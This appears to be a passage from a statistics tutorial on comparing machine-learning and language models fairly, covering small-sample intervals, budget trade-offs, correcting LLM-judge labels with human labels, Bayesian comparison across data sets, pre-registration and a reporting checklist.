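When nobody is going to train the models, every labelled example can go into the test. Using the same examples to improve the prompt inflates the score, because that is a form of tuning. A prompt may also contain a few solved examples, and Pecher and colleagues report that changing only their order can take a model from leading results to random guessing. The evaluator should take the solved examples from outside the test set, and either fix their order in advance or average the score over several orders.

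Bootstrap intervals are unreliable on small tests for comparisons as well as for single scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated right-or-wrong answers from two models and found that no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test and the *Bonett–Price interval*, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the usual formula.

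For classifiers A and B, the 7 and 4 disagreements among 56 people become 8 and 5 among 58. A's lead is then 3/58, or 5.2 points, and the interval runs from B leading by 7 points to A leading by 17. This interval is only slightly wider than the bootstrap interval and leads to the same conclusion.

### Labels, splits or repeated answers?

Suppose an evaluator has $1,200 to compare two language models. Writing a question with a reliable answer key costs $20, and one answer from each model costs $0.20 in total, including automatic marking against the key. As in the earlier example, each model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. With n questions and K answers to each, the standard error of the difference is

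√( (1/12 + 1/(3K)) / n )

| Answers per question from each model | Questions the budget allows | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 57 | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 30 | 5.4 points |

The first few repeated answers are worth collecting, since going from one answer to five means giving up only two questions. The best number is the square root of the product of two ratios: answer variance to question variance (here 4) and the cost of a question to the cost of a pair of answers (here 100). That gives √400 = 20. If a person had to mark the answers at $5 per pair, the best number would fall to √16 = 4.

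If the algorithms need retraining, the evaluator can choose between paying for new labels and paying for new splits. Suppose another labelled interview costs $20, training both algorithms on another split costs $2, and each split uses 20% of the interviews for testing. If the algorithms disagree on 20% of people and the results depend only on the test examples, the standard errors are as follows.

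| Spending | Interviews | Splits | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 275 | 1 | 6.0 points |
| $1,200 on interviews | 335 | 1 | 5.5 points |
| $1,200 on splits | 275 | 601 | 2.7 points |
| $38 on splits, the rest on interviews | 333 | 20 | 2.7 points |

The first 19 extra splits reduce the error to 3.0 points for $38, so they should come before any new labels. After that, neither more splits nor more labels would reduce the error much at this budget. With $12,000, 20 splits and 598 new interviews would reduce it to 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for splits alone. Real clinical interviews cost far more than $20 each, which is another reason to do the splits first.

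### Cheap automatic labels

A language model can mark thousands of answers for the price of a few human labels. Such a *judge* makes systematic mistakes, for example by preferring long answers, but a small human-labelled set can correct them. The method, *prediction-powered inference*, combines the two kinds of label:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled items) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) on the labelled items

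The second part measures and removes the judge's error. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased.

Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly. The judge wrongly passes 7.5% of all answers and wrongly fails 2.5%, so its pass rate is 80%. With 1,000 judged answers and no correction, the 95% interval would be about 77.5% to 82.5%, which is narrow and wrong. For λ = 1, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected estimate as

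p(1 − p)/n + ( e − (p − θ)² )/m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, θ the true accuracy, e the share of answers the judge marks wrongly, n the number of judged answers and m the number of human labels. With 50 human labels, the standard error is √(0.00016 + 0.00195), or 4.6 points, compared with 6.1 points for the human labels alone. The best weight, about 0.74, lowers the standard error to 4.3 points, the same as 99 human labels would give on their own.

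Arawjo gives a general formula for how many times more human labels the correction is worth:

1 / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − m/N) )

N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers the method worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, considers the judge too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2, and requires at least 15 human labels.

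Ranking two models requires a better judge than scoring one. In the example, ρ² is 0.52 for one model's score. To compare two models, the judge has to predict the difference between their marks. If the models are equally accurate and disagree on 20% of questions, and the judge's mistakes on their answers are independent, ρ² falls to 0.37. The same 50 human labels are then equivalent to about 77 labels, and the judge no longer meets Arawjo's rule of thumb.

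Some judges are much weaker. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers in 68% of cases. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, ρ² would be about 0.13. Newer models may do better, but people also disagree with one another about which answer is better.

Evaluators of the newest models face a further limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

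The standard correction also requires the human-labelled items to be a random sample of all the items, so it is not valid if people label only the easy or doubtful ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods also don't account for choosing the next comparison based on earlier votes, and develops one that does.

An evaluator should apply the correction even when the judge agrees closely with humans. For ratings on a scale, Arawjo found that uncorrected tests produced the most false positives when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias in favour of one model becomes statistically significant.

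### Several small data sets for one task

When patients come from several hospitals, Collins and colleagues recommend building the model on all but one hospital, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. This shows how much the results vary from place to place. The developers of a risk score for COVID-19 patients did this with nine regions of the UK, and the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in each. With two algorithms, the evaluator can also count in how many hospitals each one performs better.

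A Bayesian model can combine the gaps between A and B on several data sets to estimate the probability that A is better, that B is better, or that the two are practically equal. It starts from a *prior*, which describes which gaps were plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the data.

With few examples, the prior matters a lot. Suppose A leads by 4 points on one data set and 2 points on another, each with a standard error of 3 points. Suppose also that a gap of less than 1 point makes no practical difference. If the true gap is the same on both data sets, the pooled lead is 3 points with a standard error of 2.1. The prior in each row is a normal distribution centered on zero.

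| Standard deviation of the prior | A better | Practically equal | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 31% | 65% | 4% |
| 2 points | 61% | 34% | 5% |
| 10 points | 82% | 15% | 3% |

An evaluator who expects small gaps would call these models equal, and one who expects large gaps would choose A. Reporting the results under several priors lets readers see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

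*Is the Best Better?* (Szymański and Gorman, 2020) applied a fuller version to the six part-of-speech taggers. Szymański and Gorman ran ten-fold cross-validation 20 times on both the Penn Treebank and OntoNotes, which gave 200 differences for each pair of taggers on each data set. Their model accounts for the correlation between overlapping folds. It also allows the true gap to vary between data sets, with one prior for the average gap and another for how much it varies. They treated a gap of up to 0.2 points in accuracy as practically equal.

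| First and second tagger | First better | Practically equal | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, LAPOS | 12% | 62% | 27% |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 21% | 12% | 67% |
| NLP4J, Flair | 15% | 6% | 80% |

The Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS was doubtful, and the two now count as practically equal. This result depends largely on the choice of margin, since the lead was only 0.13 points on the standard split, which is inside the margin. Szymański and Gorman based the margin on the width of the confidence intervals to make their results comparable with the earlier ones. For other uses, they recommend a margin with a practical meaning, such as how much human annotators differ.

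Flair significantly outperformed NLP4J on all 40 random splits, yet its estimated probability of being better on a new data set is only 80%. Two data sets provide little evidence of how much a lead varies from one data set to the next, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Szymański and Gorman state that the estimates are valid only if the data sets are a representative sample of a coherent population. These two contain largely the same newspaper articles with different labels, so they may provide less evidence than two independent data sets would.

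Szymański and Gorman drew the model's parameters 50,000 times and recorded, for each draw, which of the three outcomes was most likely on a new data set. The 80% is the share of draws in which "Flair better" was the most likely outcome, which is not quite the probability that Flair would win on the next data set.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

Every procedure here leaves the evaluator with choices that can change the winner, including the metric, the number of folds, the margin and the prior. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers who dislike the result of one random split may be tempted to draw another. If two models are equally good and ties are rare, someone who draws up to five independent test sets has a 97% chance of seeing their preferred model ahead at least once. The evaluator should therefore write down the models, metric, tuning budget, seeds and test before seeing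 any scores.

The plan should also include a rule for when to stop collecting data. Testing after each of five equal batches, and stopping as soon as the P value is below 0.05, raises the false positive rate to about 14%. Dividing the threshold by five keeps the rate below 5% but reduces power.

### When no winner can be named

Even a careful procedure often fails to identify a best model. In *Predictors of guideline-concordant treatment intensification in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer* (2026), researchers compared six methods using nested cross-validation, with 20 repetitions of five outer parts. They name the decision tree as best at distinguishing the two groups of patients, but their table gives the random forest a higher average AUC, 0.735 against 0.709. Logistic regression was more accurate than either. Judging by the scores, each test part contained only eight or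 nine patients, and the AUCs had standard deviations of about 0.2 across the parts. These data are therefore not enough to choose a method.

An evaluator may still have to choose a model. For classifiers A and B, assume again that true gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. A's observed lead of 5.4 points then implies an expected true lead of only 0.6 points. A clinic that picks A has a 38% chance of being wrong, though usually by a small margin, and its expected loss from picking A instead of the better model is 0.5 points. For 1,000 interviews a year, that is five judgements, and further testing could prevent the loss of at most five a year on average.

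If B is much cheaper, faster or easier to explain, the clinic could reasonably choose it and accept an expected loss of six more wrong judgements per 1,000 interviews than with A. If a wrong judgement has serious consequences, or the choice will affect a million people, collecting more labels first is better. The calculation depends on the prior, but it frames the decision in terms of the consequences of a mistake, which a P value of 0.55 can't do.

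### A reporting checklist

- State whether the claim is about trained models or learning algorithms, and which population it covers.
- Give the number of examples and of independent units, such as patients or scenarios, and say how they got into the data set.
- List every model and setting tried, and say which examples served for tuning.
- Report the number of splits, seeds and answers per question.
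- For each important pair, give the difference with its interval and the number of examples that only one of the two got right.
- Give rank intervals if there are more than two models, and name the correction for multiple comparisons.
- For automatic labels, report how many items people also labelled, how those items were chosen, and ρ² for the difference between models.
- Separate what the plan fixed in advance from what came later, including the margin and any prior.
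- Publish the result for every example, so that others can resample the data themselves.
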